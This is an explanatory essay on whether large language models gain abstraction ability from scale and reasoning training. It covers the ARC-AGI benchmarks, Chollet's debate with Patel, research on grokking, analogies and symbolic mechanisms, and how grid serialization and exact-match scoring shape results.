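# The case that AI models gain abstraction ability from scale and reasoning training

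## What the claim says and whom it answers

In AI research, abstraction means finding the general rule behind a few examples and applying it to a new case. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, did badly for years on puzzles that test this ability. Proponents of scaling expected the failure to pass, and they hold that larger models, more data and more computing power, along with some training in reasoning, are enough to produce the ability. Critics think a different kind of system is needed. Much of the argument has centered on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored zero on the first version. By November 2026, the top scores on the three versions in ARC Prize's *Results* were 98.5%, 95.8% and 100%, though the third score depends on the software that connects the model to the puzzles.

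Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the broadest, adjusts the model's internal parameters, or weights, to predict each next token (a word fragment, digit or punctuation mark) in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model. Researchers found in 2022 that a model often does better on a hard question when it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Reasoning training, which reached leading models in late 2024, builds on that finding. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to reward, makes the chains of thought that led to correct answers more likely.

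### An ARC task, worked through

François Chollet introduced the puzzles as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), while he worked at Google. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, followed by a new input. The solver has to build the missing output from scratch, including its height and width. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, each cell takes one of ten colours, and a single wrong cell fails the task. The 2019 rules allowed three attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of two attempts and a median of three example pairs per task.

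In this small invented task, the digits stand for colours: 0 is black, 1 blue, 2 red, 3 green, 4 yellow and 5 grey.

```
               Input           Output

Example 1      2 0 0 0 5       2 2 2 2 5
               0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0

Example 2      0 0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0 0
               0 3 0 5 0 0     0 3 3 5 0 0

Example 3      5 0 0 4 0       5 4 4 4 0
               0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0

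New input      0 1 0 0
               0 0 0 0
               0 0 0 0
               0 5 0 0
```

The first pair fits several rules. The colour might fill every black cell in its row, spread three cells to the right, or run until it hits grey. The second pair eliminates the first two, since the green spreads by one cell and leaves black cells at both ends of its row. The third pair runs leftwards, so direction is not part of the rule. The remaining rule is "join the coloured cell to the grey one with a straight line in its own colour", and the answer to the new input is a blue column running down to the grey cell. No example contained a vertical line, so a solver that had settled on "draw along the row" would fail here. The format is meant to expose this sort of mistake.

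A solver needs only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge: that objects hold together and persist, that some things act towards goals, that one can count and compare small numbers, and that shapes have symmetries, insides and outsides. This knowledge doesn't include language or anything learned at school, and children have most of it by about the age of four.

The benchmark now has three generations. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the benchmark, describes all three. ARC-AGI-1 tests whether a solver can infer a new rule from static grids, and a task takes a person about 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but tests longer reasoning, in which the solver must apply several rules in sequence or interpret symbols, and a task takes about 300 seconds. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions,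 and tests whether a player can explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

### Skill, intelligence and stored programs

Chollet designed ARC to accompany his definition of a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition allows for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the test cases lie from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and spend the same hours on an unfamiliar game, the one that ends up playing better is more intelligent. Skill is only the output of this learning process, and a developer can produce any amount of it with enough data or built-in knowledge. Strong chess is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a person, who must have learned it with a general ability to learn, but not in a chess program.

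The formal version distinguishes an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it produces, which people conflate in everyday talk. A skill program is a fixed procedure that maps situations in one task to responses. For ARC, the rule about joining the coloured cell to the grey one is a skill program, and the intelligent system is whatever came up with that rule after looking at three pairs of grids.

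Chollet did not present his definition as the only valid one, and not everyone accepts it as complete. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence as a whole reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition so closely linked to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. Both objections affect how much an ARC score proves, but they don't help proponents of scaling much, because most of them want to say that models have the very ability Chollet described.

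The definition also leaves open what kind of machine could satisfy it. Chollet took up that question in June 2024, when he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a million-dollar prize for solving ARC. The transcript of his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, is still the fullest statement of the disagreement. Chollet distinguished two things that people call reasoning. One is fetching a stored template for the problem, filling in the new values and running it. The other is synthesizing a new program on the spot from pieces of old ones when no stored template fits. He argued that language models do the first and hardly ever the second.

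His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. Models of the time could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed at nine. Someone who had the general algorithm would find a shift of nine no harder than a shift of three. ARC illustrates the same point more broadly. Each task can be solved with a very short Python program, but the tasks are new, so models have no stored solution to retrieve. Children solve the puzzles and models do not, even though models know far more than any child.

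Patel offered Google's Gemini 1.5 as a counterexample. Given a grammar book and dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, the model could translate into that language, although it was absent from the training data. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training text and reused it. He may be right, but nearly any success could be explained the same way as long as nobody can search the training data. With ARC, he tried to create a test whose results neither side could explain that way.

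### What counts as scaling

About fifteen minutes into the conversation, Patel said that the "scale maximalists" he knew agreed with Chollet that size was not sufficient. They expected to also need adaptive compute, which is computation a model does while answering a problem, or some form of reinforcement learning. They thought this would be a fairly straightforward addition to what a large pretrained model already contains. Chollet replied that this addition "is everything" and "is the important part."

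Patel and Chollet returned to the subject forty minutes later, and this time Patel described the training method. In his account, pretraining builds a library of representations, and reinforcement learning then encourages the model to continue lines of reasoning that turn out correct. His friends expected this within a couple of years. Chollet said the question was empirical, but his intuition was the opposite. He thought that enlarging the memory was easy and that the architecture for deliberate reasoning was "the very hard and unobvious part".

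By the end of that year, OpenAI's o1 and o3, models with reasoning training, had made the first breakthrough by language models on ARC-AGI-1. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation credits reasoning at test time and holds that ARC-AGI-1 resisted the scaling of pretraining throughout. A scaling proponent can reply that the missing piece arrived roughly when and how expected, on top of the expected foundation. The two sides agree on what happened but disagree about whether reinforcement learning on chains of thought is part of "scaling" or a replacement for it.

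The scaling view has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, pretraining alone is enough for a sufficiently large base model to infer new rules when prompted. In the weak version, pretraining and reasoning training together are enough. Chollet's 2024 arguments count most against the strong version. Against the weak version, he had mainly a forecast about difficulty and his view that a network trained by gradient descent is a big curve fitted to data and can generalize only close to that data.

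The Foundation reports that the latest "base LLMs" still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses that label for general-purpose models that answer in a single pass without extended reasoning, and such models have usually had plenty of training after pretraining. The finding therefore isn't the direct refutation of the strong version that it may seem to be. It shows that models do poorly on ARC when they answer without extended reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about what they learn from pretraining.

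Few people have explicitly defended the strong version. Gwern Branwen's May 2020 essay *Scaling Hypothesis* comes closest. Gwern presents the improvements that come with size as "the secret of AGI" and proposes a mechanism: small networks trained on small datasets learn superficial patterns, harder and richer problems force real learning, and a network trained on many tasks forms general expectations that let it learn the next task from fewer examples. But the essay refers to "diverse experiences", which need not be text, so its argument does not rely entirely on next-token prediction.

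Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds the weak version and denies that it is a retreat. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Patel said that reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law and asked him what the scaling hypothesis now meant. Amodei answered that his hypothesis had not changed since he wrote it down in 2017 as the "Big Blob of Compute", and that it had never been specific to language models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Patel had counted among the early believers, has moved away from both versions. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he regards 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that has ended, and predicted that models a hundred times larger would be better but not transformed. The interview predates the ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026.

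Patel told Chollet that he was playing devil's advocate and had found his friends' explanations for the ARC failures "somewhat contrived", so it would be a mistake to class him as a scaling proponent. Half a year earlier, Patel (2023) had written *Will scaling work?* as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. He ended it with odds of 70 to 30 that scaling, along with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to human-level AI by 2040. His reports of what unnamed researchers expected are second-hand, but they are early. The Believer describes the reinforcement learning recipe in December 2023, before any laboratory had shown it working on ARC, so supporters of the weak version did not make it up after the results came in.

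### Four claims and what would test them

The weak version combines four claims, and any of them could fail while the others stand:

1. Pretraining at scale produces general rules as well as stored facts.
2. Early failures on abstract puzzles came partly from the way people presented the puzzles to the models.
3. Reasoning training supplies the ability to adapt to a new task.
4. Novelty is a matter of degree, so handling it needs no separate faculty.

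The argument that models learn general rules rests on compression. A network sees much more training text than its parameters can store word for word, so a short procedure that covers many cases uses its weights better than a table of instances. Patel's Believer makes this argument, and Chollet conceded a good part of it in 2024, saying that models store reusable bits of programs because they have to compress, and that this gives them some power to generalize. He thinks that power stays local. The Skeptic has a more fundamental objection, which is that the training process did the compressing, so a model full of excellent rules might still be unable to find a new one, just as Einstein was no more intelligent after discovering relativity than before. Success on cases that almost never appear in the training text, such as the cipher with an unusual shift, would support the claim, especially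 if it grew with model size. It would count against the claim if accuracy simply followed how common a case is online.

Language models received the grids as strings of digits, and early in the 2024 conversation Patel pointed out that people would also struggle with them in that form. Chollet thought this a minor matter. He believed models could read the input, because the grids are small and use only ten symbols, and because a model with extra training on some ARC tasks copes well with slight variations of them. But that success only shows what a model can read after practice on the format, and the disputed failures happened without such practice. A fair test would keep the model and the puzzle fixed and change only how the puzzle is presented. A large rise in scores would support the proponents, as would wrong answers that apply the right rule to a misread grid. Errors that persist when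 a model demonstrably registers every cell would support Chollet.

The optimistic case for reasoning training starts from a base model that gets a hard problem right once in a hundred tries. The Believer says that rewarding that one success raises the rate to ten in a hundred, then ninety, after which harder problems come within reach. The Skeptic answers that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that the model already has. Both could be true of different training runs, and telling them apart requires testing the base model over many attempts. If the trained model solves problems that the base model never solves in a very large sample, that would favour the Believer. Chollet has meanwhile partly changed his view of the underlying mechanism. He and his colleagues now say that one can interpret a chain of thought as a program in natural language, which puts it much closer to synthesising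 a program than to fetching a stored one. They still object that reasoning models do well where pretraining covered the subject and training had a reliable way to check answers, whereas human reasoning does not depend on prior knowledge of the domain in this way. Gains that carry over to subjects without checkable answers, or to unfamiliar kinds of task, would be evidence against this objection.

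A correct grid is also weaker evidence than it seems. *PotARCin* (2026) returns to ARC-AGI-1, where scores are near the maximum, and tests whether a model that infers a rule can reuse it across closely related applications. A person who understood the joining rule above could presumably also spot a wrong answer or make up a new example. A model that produces the right output but cannot do these things has learned something narrower than the rule.

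The claim about novelty is the hardest to pin down, partly because the two men were closer on it than their tone suggests. Patel proposed that generalization is a spectrum along which people vary, with language models at the early end. Chollet said "I think so", and added at other points that human thought always mixes pattern matching with reasoning. He disagrees with Patel about what lies at the far end. He argues that because the space of possible tasks is infinite and the world keeps changing, training can only cover a small fraction of the tasks that may come up, and that handling the rest takes an ability to search for new programs to some depth. Trenton Bricken, an earlier guest of Patel's, had suggested instead that intelligence is just memory with associations at many levels. A sceptical commentary on the conversation, *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to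 AGI*, attributes much of the friction to Patel judging intelligence by what a system can produce, while Chollet judges it by how the system produces it.

Observation can still bear on it. If performance falls gradually as tasks move away from the training data, and falls less steeply as models improve, there is little reason to posit a separate faculty. There would be more reason if models stayed near zero for several generations on tasks that people find easy, until someone trained them on tasks of just that kind. In 2024 Chollet said he wanted to see many cases of a model adapting on the fly to something truly novel. He also agreed that a score of 80% on ARC would "quite possibly" mean that language models were on the path to general intelligence, provided that nobody had trained the model to anticipate the test. Models have since reached that score, but the ARC Prize Foundation believes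 that training on very large numbers of similar tasks has undermined the proviso for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended this. The leading laboratories do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to judge from the models' behaviour.

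## What larger pretrained models gain from size alone

Predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. A model that gives the next token a probability p can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Better predictions therefore produce a shorter file. This is the starting point of the argument that pretraining produces general rules, because a rule is usually the shortest way to store many cases.

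### Why prediction can produce rules

Modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, makes the saving easy to see. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 gives 2. On a clock with 97 hours there are 9,409 such sums, and a table of the answers takes up about 62,000 bits. A program that adds the two numbers and subtracts 97 if the total is too large needs a line or two. The minimum description length principle turns this into a general criterion. Of all the hypotheses H that could account for some data D, it picks the one with the smallest total

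L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of everything the hypothesis fails to predict. The table and the program both predict every sum, so the program wins because it is shorter. It also works for sums that nobody put in the table.

Next-token training measures only the second term. It doesn't penalize a network for using its weights to store a table, so the pressure towards short rules has to come from other sources. One is limited capacity, since the training text far exceeds what the weights can hold. Another is regularization, a family of training techniques that favour simpler solutions. But a larger model has more room to memorize, so limited capacity supports the case for larger models only if developers add more data, and more varied data, as they add weights.

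A network can also find the rule when it has ample capacity to memorize the table. If researchers train a small network on part of the 97-hour table, it soon gets all the training sums right and nearly all the others wrong. If they keep training long after that, its accuracy on the unseen sums can jump to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. In the 2024 interview (*Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, the podcast's own page), Patel cited it as evidence that deep learning has a memorizing regime and a generalizing one. Chollet replied that grokking was decades old and an instance of minimum description length. He said the network first stores a point-by-point mapping, then prunes it until it starts to generalize, which he called "memorization plus regularization". When Patel asked whether that was just generalization, Chollet agreed that it "absolutely leads to generalization".

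This leaves little to dispute within a single task, but grokking only suggests that the same process could yield an ability to learn new tasks. The network in the example learned one rule from thousands of sums, over many passes through the same data, whereas a language model sees most of its text only once or a few times. The Skeptic in Patel's 2023 debate complains that networks learn inefficiently. He argues that a child who is told the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately understands the night sky in a new way, while a network needs many examples of the idea in many contexts. Transfer between subjects is better evidence for the Believer. Training on code makes a model better at reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that the model has learned some structure that the two share.

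### Picking up a task from its context

ARC gives a solver about three examples, and a standard language model can't change its weights in response to them. It can only learn from them as it reads, which researchers call in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measures this by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

Pretraining rewards this ability because conventions vary between documents. For example, a spreadsheet may put the day before the month, a novel may give its hero a nickname, and a programmer may make up function names. Stored facts don't help much with these. A model predicts the rest of a document better if it works out the conventions from the first few lines. Because the next document has different conventions, training strengthens the procedure for working them out. The best-known such procedure is the induction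 head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it there.

Larger models should be better at abstraction if they hold more parts to combine. Chollet accepted in an interview that larger models learn from fewer examples, and he explained that they have "more reusable building blocks". He still expected them to fail on anything truly new.

### The dispute over analogies

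For a while, the best evidence that language models could find rules in context came from analogy problems. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) compared GPT-3 with UCLA students. They invented a test called Digit Matrices, based on Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of digits with the last cell missing. An easy one might have the rows 1 3 5, 2 4 6 and 3 5 ?, where the answer is 7. Harder ones combine up to three rules or use logical operations such as OR and XOR.

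With no practice or worked examples, GPT-3 had 1.88 times the odds of being correct that 40 students had when it had to write the answer, and 6.27 times their odds when it could choose from a list. (If the students were right half the time, 1.88 times their odds would mean a score of 65%.) On letter strings, where a solver sees p q r s turn into p q r t and has to change e f g h in the same way, its odds were 1.76 times those of 57 students. GPT-3 also tended to fail on the kinds of problems that students found hard. OpenAI had trained this version, text-davinci-003, on human feedback as well, so the results don't show the effect of pretraining alone. Earlier versions did well on only some of the tasks.

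Critics suspected that GPT-3 relied on its familiarity with the standard alphabet. In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested it on letter strings with larger steps and a shuffled alphabet. Its accuracy fell sharply on most problem types, while people still did well. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell used shuffled alphabets and strings of non-letter symbols. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), a review of analogy models, they compared GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 136 people, who did significantly better than all three models.

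Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. Suppose the alphabet begins m t c r w k p b g z. If m t c r turns into m t c k, the last letter has moved two places, so w k p b should turn into w k p z. To solve this, you have to keep track of positions, which language models of the time did badly. Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, and compared it with about 100 people on each version of the test. Without code, GPT-4 did worse than people. With code, the difference was no longer significant. It solved 40 of 60 problems with a step of one letter and 30 of 60 with a step of two. Consistent with the counting explanation, it missed nine of the ten sequence-extension problems with a step of two, and in those nine it had not used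 code to measure the step. Its scores were nearly the same on a newly shuffled alphabet, so it probably hadn't learned the published problems.

However, code wasn't the only difference between the two conditions. GPT-4 was told to give only the answer when it didn't have code, but it usually wrote out a long chain of thought when it did. Some of the improvement may have come from that writing, so the experiment can't establish whether GPT-4 had struggled because it had trouble counting or because it had to answer immediately. Either explanation makes it hard to argue that GPT-4 could only repeat alphabetical patterns from its training text.

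Later tests of reasoning models used other kinds of analogy. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports accuracies of 83% to 91% on analogical reasoning questions. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on Raven-type problems, and both did much worse on a harder version. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6% to 17.0%, although it wrote 3.4 times as many reasoning tokens on the harder version, and DeepSeek's R1 fell from 80.6% to 23.2%. The harder version had longer rules and a wider range of values, and it simulated uncertainty about what the solver was seeing, so the drop has several possible causes. Both models came out in January 2025 and are far behind the models of late 2026. The first reasoning models evidently still had the brittleness that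 critics found in GPT-3.

### Rule-like machinery inside the models

Accuracy alone doesn't show how a model reached its answers, so some researchers have looked for the rules inside the network. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used a simple abstract task in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave a model triples of random tokens that followed the pattern ABA or ABB, then had it complete a new triple. Meta's Llama-3.1 70B was right 95% of the time after two examples. Because the tokens were random, the model couldn't rely on associations between particular words.

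Yang and colleagues intervened on attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another. They ran the model on pairs of prompts like these:

```
Prompt 1 (ABA)   dog lamp dog    fern coin fern    salt cup __   answer: salt
Prompt 2 (ABB)   lamp dog dog    coin fern fern    cup salt __   answer: salt
```

Then they copied the output of certain heads from the second run into the first. The correct answer is "salt" in both prompts, so a head that carried the word itself would change nothing. A head that carried the role, "repeat the second item", should push the first prompt's answer towards "cup". Some heads did exactly that. The results fit a three-stage process:

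- Heads in the early layers mark each token with its role, A or B, according to which other token it matches.
- Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next.
- Heads in the late layers look up the token that has that role in the unfinished triple.

When Yang and colleagues disabled the heads with the largest effects, the probability of a correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to disable almost all of the other heads to get the same result. The role markers still carried some information about the specific tokens, so they were not fully abstract. But a simple classifier trained to identify the rule from one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on a completely different set.

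Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 12 more models and found the same three stages in every Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 (Google) and Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) model. The four GPT-2 models from 2019 did poorly on the task and had no robust role-marking heads. They suggest that the mechanism may appear only above a certain model size or amount of training data. Their results make model size the less likely explanation, because GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma-2 model, which succeeded, has only a little over 2 billion.

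In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on the ABA/ABB task, keeping the size almost constant at about 90 million weights while varying the data. To detect role markers, they replaced the internal marker for one role with the marker for the other and counted how often the network's answer changed to the one the opposite rule would give.

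| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with uniform data | Flip rate with diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% (200) | 100% (100,000) |
| Vocabulary | 0% (50 tokens) | close to 100% (500 or more) |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |
| Share of tokens that only ever fill one role | near 0% (all) | 98% (none) |

The networks in the last row scored near the maximum on ordinary test problems regardless of their training data. When every token always filled the same role, a network could solve the problems by memorizing which tokens were As and which were Bs. With a small vocabulary, such networks failed once Li and Webb reversed the roles, even though their earlier accuracy was high. The shortcut wasn't always permanent, because networks with small vocabularies developed role markers if training continued long after accuracy levelled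 off, much as in grokking. Even a simpler network with 17 million weights and no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100% on diverse data.

If this carries over to full-size models, size gets too much of the credit for their gains, and it would matter mainly because a bigger network can absorb more varied data. In 2024, Chollet similarly attributed progress on school mathematics more to training data than to size. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion about neurons shared by several languages. Their importance grows from one generation of models to the next, and this growth follows the generation more closely than the parameter count. Li and Webb's result may well not carry over, though, because their networks were trained only on the one task, reproduced only the first of the three stages, and applied the rule by a different method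 from large models.

Most of this work comes from overlapping groups, and Taylor Webb is an author of both analogy papers and both of these studies. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) is an independent check, and it bears on whether a test can miss a mechanism the model already has. Gemma 2-2B completes ABA triples correctly only 17% of the time after one example, but 99% of the time after ten. Wessel found largely the same attention heads at work in both cases, with up to eight times the effect after ten examples. Copying their outputs from a ten-example run into a one-example run raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. Even with no examples, copying the outputs of the middle and late heads raised it from 1% to 56%.

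So a model can score 17% and still contain nearly everything it needs. But the ten-example run had already inferred the rule, and the signal copied from it included that rule. In the condition without examples, there was no rule to find, and the same prompt produced A or B depending on which run Wessel had copied from. The model's unused ability was therefore mostly the ability to apply a rule.

Chollet could also accept all of this and call the machinery a stored template with blanks, since repetition patterns are common in text. The finding does count against the lesson he drew from the Caesar cipher, because these heads work for tokens in general and not just for memorized cases. But the ABA/ABB task has two possible rules, while an ARC solver must find one among a huge number, often by combining several simpler ones.

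### Low scores on ARC-AGI-1

The ARC-AGI-1 results are the main evidence against the strong version of the scaling view, which holds that pretraining is enough. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o, released four years later, scored about 5%. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* gives about 10% for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's very large model of early 2025, and over 95% for people. The strong version did badly as a forecast, because after five years of growth, pretrained models still could not solve most of these puzzles on sight.

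It is harder to tell from three numbers whether size had any effect. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, and the models also differ in their data and in their training after pretraining. Three example pairs and a new input at the maximum grid size contain 6,300 cells, so the largest tasks would not have fit within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. Reading grids as strings of digits may have held all three models back.

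The scoring also hides gradual improvement. A single wrong cell fails the task, so a model that gets each cell of a 100-cell grid right 95% of the time, with independent errors, produces a perfect grid 0.6% of the time. At 99% per cell it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. In the interview, Patel made a related point using a graph from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which plots success on a set of programming problems on a logarithmic scale. Small models solved a problem perhaps once in a thousand attempts, larger ones once in a hundred and then once in ten. An ordinary leaderboard wouldn't show the first of these steps. But this argument only covers errors in carrying out the right rule. A model that applies the wrong rule will get many cells wrong together, and copying more reliably won't help it.

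A direct answer might fail for a more basic reason, even if the model has the right parts. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so if it answers immediately, it has to settle on a rule in a single pass through its layers, before it writes the first cell. This leaves almost no room to try one idea, see that it fails on the second example and start again, as a person might. We would therefore expect a low score both from a model without rules and from one that has plenty of rules but no opportunity to test them.

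That explanation is convenient for scaling proponents because hidden abilities can excuse any bad result, so it needs evidence other than the score. Wessel's experiment provides some for a very simple task. For ARC, Chollet himself mentioned a suggestive case. A small model by the researcher Jack Cole scored 1% to 2% with its weights frozen and about 35% when it could update them on each test task. Its weights clearly held more than the frozen score showed. But the model had trained on millions of generated ARC puzzles, so this doesn't show that ordinary pretraining builds the same parts.

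### What a controlled comparison would need

A proper test of size would use a family of base models with the same architecture and training text, differing only in their number of weights. A second family would hold size constant and vary the amount and diversity of the text, as Li and Webb did on a small scale. The training text for both families would have to exclude ARC puzzles and imitations of them, and outsiders would need to be able to search it to confirm this. Every model would get the tasks in the same format and answer each one many times, so that a rise from one success in a thousand to one in a hundred would be detectable. The researchers would also need to record which rule each wrong answer followed, not just whether the grid was entirely correct.

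Newer models with reasoning switched off are a poor substitute for base models, because turning off the chain of thought doesn't undo the training that came after pretraining. Some also write out a few steps in the answer itself, so a high score wouldn't show that pretraining alone was enough. Their low scores as of March 2026 make it unlikely that slightly larger models would have done well when answering directly. But a model that has learned to work problems out in writing may be worse than its base model at answering directly.

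The most direct test would be to give every model in the first family the same reasoning training and compare how much each one improves. If the models all started near zero and the larger ones gained far more, size must have built something that the original scores didn't measure. If they all gained about the same, the improvement would be due to the reasoning training.

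## How turning a grid into text makes a puzzle harder

A language model reads tokens in sequence, so someone has to write an ARC grid out as text before a model can attempt the puzzle. This step, called serialization, usually writes the grid row by row, with a digit for each colour and separators between cells and between rows. The text contains everything in the grid, but the model has to work out some things that a person sees at a glance.

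### One grid written out as text

In the joining puzzle described earlier, the new input had a blue cell (1) some way above a grey one (5). With a slash to mark the end of each row, it looks like this:

```
As a grid      As text

0 1 0 0        0 1 0 0 / 0 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 0 / 0 5 0 0
0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0
0 5 0 0
```

If every digit and every separator is one token, a row of w cells takes up 2w tokens. Neighbouring cells in a row are then 2 tokens apart, and neighbouring cells in a column are 2w tokens apart. The distance between neighbours in a column is 8 tokens in this grid and 60 in a grid 30 cells wide, the widest that ARC allows. A full 30 by 30 output takes 1,800 tokens. These numbers depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Some tokenizers merge a digit with the space next to it, which halves the distances. If there are no separators, some merge neighbouring digits,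 so the cells 1, 2 and 3 become the single token 123.

Attention lets a model look back 60 tokens as directly as 2, so distance alone isn't the problem. But the model has to work out the right distance, which changes with the width of the grid. The width varies between tasks, and sometimes between the input and output of a single example.

Serialization can also change which rule looks simplest. All three examples in the joining puzzle ran along a row. In the text, they fit the rule "replace every 0 between the coloured digit and the 5 with the coloured digit", which is no longer than the intended rule. On the new input, the two rules give different answers:

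```
Intended rule      Text rule

0 1 0 0            0 1 1 1
0 1 0 0            1 1 1 1
0 1 0 0            1 1 1 1
0 5 0 0            1 5 0 0
```

Someone looking at the coloured grid would hardly consider the second rule, since it makes the line run off the right edge and come back on the left. In the text, that edge is just another separator. This example is invented, but real models also seem to form rules that suit the text. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found in *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* that when o3 read grids as text, it mostly described its rules in terms of colours or single cells, and seldom in terms of objects. In one task, the solver had to extract a shape from a patterned background. o3's rule was to find the one colour missing from both the first row and the first column, which fit the examples without referring to a shape.

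People would probably find the text hard too. *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024), a blog post by a colleague of the o3 team at OpenAI, shows a task as models receive it, in a long string of nested brackets and digits. According to the post, clever programmers would probably solve it eventually, perhaps by printing it as grids again, but most other people probably would not.

### How exact output compounds errors

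A model also has to write its answer as text, and small error rates per cell add up quickly, as in the earlier example of a 100-cell grid. If a model gets each cell right with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets all n cells of a grid right with probability pⁿ. The middle column below uses the average output size in ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set, which LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) report in *H-ARC*, a study of how people do on the benchmark.

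| Accuracy per cell | 3 by 3 grid (9 cells) | Average evaluation output (235 cells) | 30 by 30 grid (900 cells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 79% | 41% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 98% | 91% |

Suppose two models find the right rule in every task, but one writes each cell correctly 99% of the time and the other 99.9%. On outputs of average size, the first would score about 9% and the second about 79%. On the leaderboard, the gap would look like a breakthrough in abstraction, although the models are equally good at finding rules.

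Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the task length at which a model's chance of finishing without an error falls to one half. The answer is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which comes to 69 cells at 99% accuracy per cell and 693 at 99.9%. The largest square grids within those limits are 8 by 8 and 26 by 26. If most of a benchmark's tasks fall between those two sizes, a steady improvement in copying will produce a sudden jump in the score.

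Real errors are not independent, and Sinha and colleagues measured how they accumulate. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, so the models only had to look up numbers and add them. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth, fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. The error rate per turn rose as the task went on, and rose further when the researchers planted mistakes in the earlier answers. A model that writes a large grid in one go may therefore do worse than the table suggests. Earlier mistakes did not make models that reasoned before answering more likely to err.

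Giving credit for each correct cell would make progress look smoother. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, models in the GPT-3 family improved suddenly under an all-or-nothing score and gradually under one that counted wrong tokens. But the gradual score, according to the survey, rewards answers for resembling the right one. This matters a lot in ARC, where many outputs are mostly a copy of the input, so a model could get 95% of the cells right without any idea of the rule.

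The evidence also suggests that stray errors were not the main cause of failure. LeGris and colleagues examined wrong answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that read the grids as text. Among answers with the right height and width, the average error was 19% of the grid's cells. Occasional slips would have left most wrong grids only a cell or two off, so Claude must often have misread something, lost its place or followed the wrong rule.

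### GPT-4 with the same tasks in other forms

Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, came close to a fair test of the presentation argument, which would change only the format. They took 50 easy ARC tasks that a search program with just 15 operations had already solved. GPT-4 solved 13 of them in the best text format and explained only 3 of those correctly. Even small changes in format mattered. Without worked examples of reasoning in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 5 tasks when the grids were written as unseparated digits and 12 when they were written as colour words separated by commas.

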